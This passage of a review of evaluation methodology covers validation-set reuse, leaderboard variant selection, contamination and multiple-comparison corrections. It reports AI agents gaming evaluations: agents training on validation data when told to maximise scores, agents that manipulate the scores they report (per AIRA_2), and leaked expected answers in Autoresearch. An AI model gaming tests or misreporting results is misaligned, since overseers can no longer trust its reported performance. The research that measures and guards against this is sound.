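Zrnic and Hardt prove a similar result for analysts who rely mostly on their first answers and give less and less weight to new ones, provided that the answers contain added noise. Both kinds of analyst would struggle to build the majority vote, which needs every earlier score. The theory also covers some optimisation algorithms. They argue that human habits resemble these models, but they do not estimate λ for real researchers.

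Recht and colleagues add that researchers may act as if they were using the Ladder, because they build mainly on models that beat the previous record. They found little evidence to decide between this explanation and model similarity.

### AI agents that tune against one validation set

An AI agent can run hundreds of experiments without tiring, so it could wear out a validation set, the data used to compare candidate models, much faster than a person could. Experiments with agents can also test another explanation for the lack of overfitting. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) estimates how much a model could have overfitted from the length of the shortest description that would let an expert rebuild it. Only a limited number of models have short descriptions, so the union bound can cover them all.

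Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this idea with agents that ran on Claude. An "explorer" agent trained models and saw only their validation scores, for up to several hundred rounds. Another agent summarised the explorer's method in 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh "reproducer" agent had to build the model from only that summary and the training data.

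Across eight datasets, the explorers' validation scores stayed close to their scores on a hidden holdout. With 32-token summaries, reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's performance, or did better, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. This is good evidence that the successful methods were simple, but the formal guarantee is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation points, the union bound over all 32-token summaries guarantees the reproducer's score only to within about 20 points.

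Bertran and colleagues also tried giving the explorer a single bit instead of scores, indicating whether its latest model had beaten its best so far. The agents did as well as before, or slightly better, on all eight datasets. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, the seventh improvement can occur in only 14 million ways. For 5,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees with 95% probability that every record-setting model's score is within 4.7 percentage points of its true value. The observed gaps between validation and holdout scores were at most 1.9 percentage points.

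The result changed when the agents could read the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score by any means. Some agents trained their models on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer at each of these 38 checkpoints, and at six of the other 64. A failed reproduction could therefore be a useful warning of overfitting. The experiment made cheating easy, so it does not show how often agents overfit in ordinary work.

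*AIRA_2* (2026) reports a more worrying figure from MLE-bench, a benchmark in which agents enter past Kaggle competitions. In earlier experiments, choosing each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap to reuse of the validation set and to agents that manipulate the scores they report, and adds that software bugs can also inflate scores. But this comparison overstates the harm from reuse, because choosing by test score also picks submissions that were lucky on the test set, and so would win more medals even if no agent had overfitted.

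Automated searches over model settings show less damage. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed many such searches and found no overtuning in about 60% of runs. Bertran and colleagues describe the overtuning in the rest as usually mild, though the chosen settings were sometimes worse than the defaults. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), validation and test results improved together over 200 search steps, with a small gap between them.

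With a small budget, too little searching can be a bigger problem than overfitting. *RoboPhD* (2026) tested two systems that improve AI agents by repeatedly rewriting them. One of these, GEPA, could try only about seven candidates when it scored each on 200 validation examples, but about 13 when it scored each on 100. Halving the validation set this way improved test scores in all eight comparisons across the two systems.

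GEPA did worse in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), which used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. It raised scores on the tasks used for tuning, but scores on a second set of tasks improved little or fell. The paper treats this as benchmark overfitting, though if the second set contained different kinds of work, that difference could explain part of the gap.

### Choosing the best of many private variants

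Leaderboards can mislead even when nobody adapts a model to them. On Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many private variants and published only the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4.

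Variants tested in parallel form a fixed list, so a Bonferroni correction for 27 tests would account for choosing the best one. But readers cannot apply the correction unless they know about the other 26. The reuse becomes adaptive only when a company uses the votes to develop its next variant.

How much a company gains depends on the number of votes and how much the variants really differ. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. The 95% margins were about 20 points, so the difference is ordinary sampling error. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points too high. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, but part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

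Their simulation is less informative. The paper summarizes it inconsistently, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, objected that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differ. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that the bias disappears as new users vote.

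New votes help because they are fresh data. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. The early votes would still bias the score slightly if they still counted. Scoring the released model only on new votes would remove the bias. Singh and colleagues instead recommended publishing every variant's score and limiting each company to, for example, three private variants at a time.

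### Contamination is a separate problem

A model's training data may contain the test questions or their answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this contamination from adaptive overfitting. Contamination can make even a single, planned evaluation misleading, so correcting for the number of tests does not help. Adding noise to the scores does not help either, because the model has already learned the answers.

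Contamination and adaptive reuse can produce similar results. The guide notes that models with near-human scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, still fail on new knowledge tasks. Either problem could contribute to this, as could harder questions in the new tasks.

The guarantees in Bertran and colleagues' experiments assume that agents learn about the validation data only through scores or summaries, so contamination could also undermine them. They argue that memorised data did not drive their results, because the explorers improved gradually and very short summaries worked less well. They also barred pretrained models from tasks where the models' training data might overlap with the validation set. They accept that data collected after the agent's training would be a stronger test.

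### Corrections in current evaluations

Several evaluation papers from 2026 correct for multiple comparisons. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, ranks nine models on MMLU and applies Holm's method to all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking are not significant. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) controls the false discovery rate at 5% across 36 pairs and finds that 34 gaps remain significant, while the other two, both between neighbours, do not.

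A paper that discusses only neighbours should still correct for all 36 pairs, because the scores determine which models are neighbours. *MoE--LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026) corrects for all 28 pairs of eight systems so that the size of the family does not depend on which systems do best. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the families were declared before anyone looked at the p-values, but one of them contains only neighbouring pairs. The usual Bonferroni proof does not cover that family, because nobody can name its pairs before seeing the scores.

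The same paper calculates that correcting for 40 pairs of models requires about 2.1 times as much data for the same power. Of ten pairs with gaps of 2 to 5 points, the benchmark cannot separate four without the correction and six with it.

Another approach is to choose a few main comparisons beforehand. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) names ten, applies Holm's method to them, and reports secondary results with ordinary 95% intervals. All ten remain significant after the correction.

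A poorly chosen test can also waste data, even with a correction. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) applies the Bonferroni correction to Welch tests, which treat the two models' scores as independent. When models answer the same questions, a paired test usually has more power because it removes the variation in difficulty between questions. Mandujano Reyes recommends accounting for both the pairing and the number of comparisons.

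All these corrections count only pairs of finished systems, not the versions that developers tried on the same benchmark along the way.

A sealed holdout can protect against overfitting from those earlier trials. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes the private leaderboard as Kaggle's protection against overfitting to public scores, and *MLE-bench* (2024) ranks its agents against private leaderboards for the same reason. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends keeping a private test set and regularly adding new examples to benchmarks. *RoboPhD* reports that GEPA and a similar system, Autoresearch, limit feedback instead, returning only an average validation score and not the results for individual problems.

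*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example of information leaking without such a barrier. In its first study, agents improved a program for processing Quran recitations, and their failure reports included the expected answers. For the second study, the researchers removed those answers and set aside 107 of 258 examples. This holdout's existence was not secret from the agents, but only the researchers could run the final programs on it.
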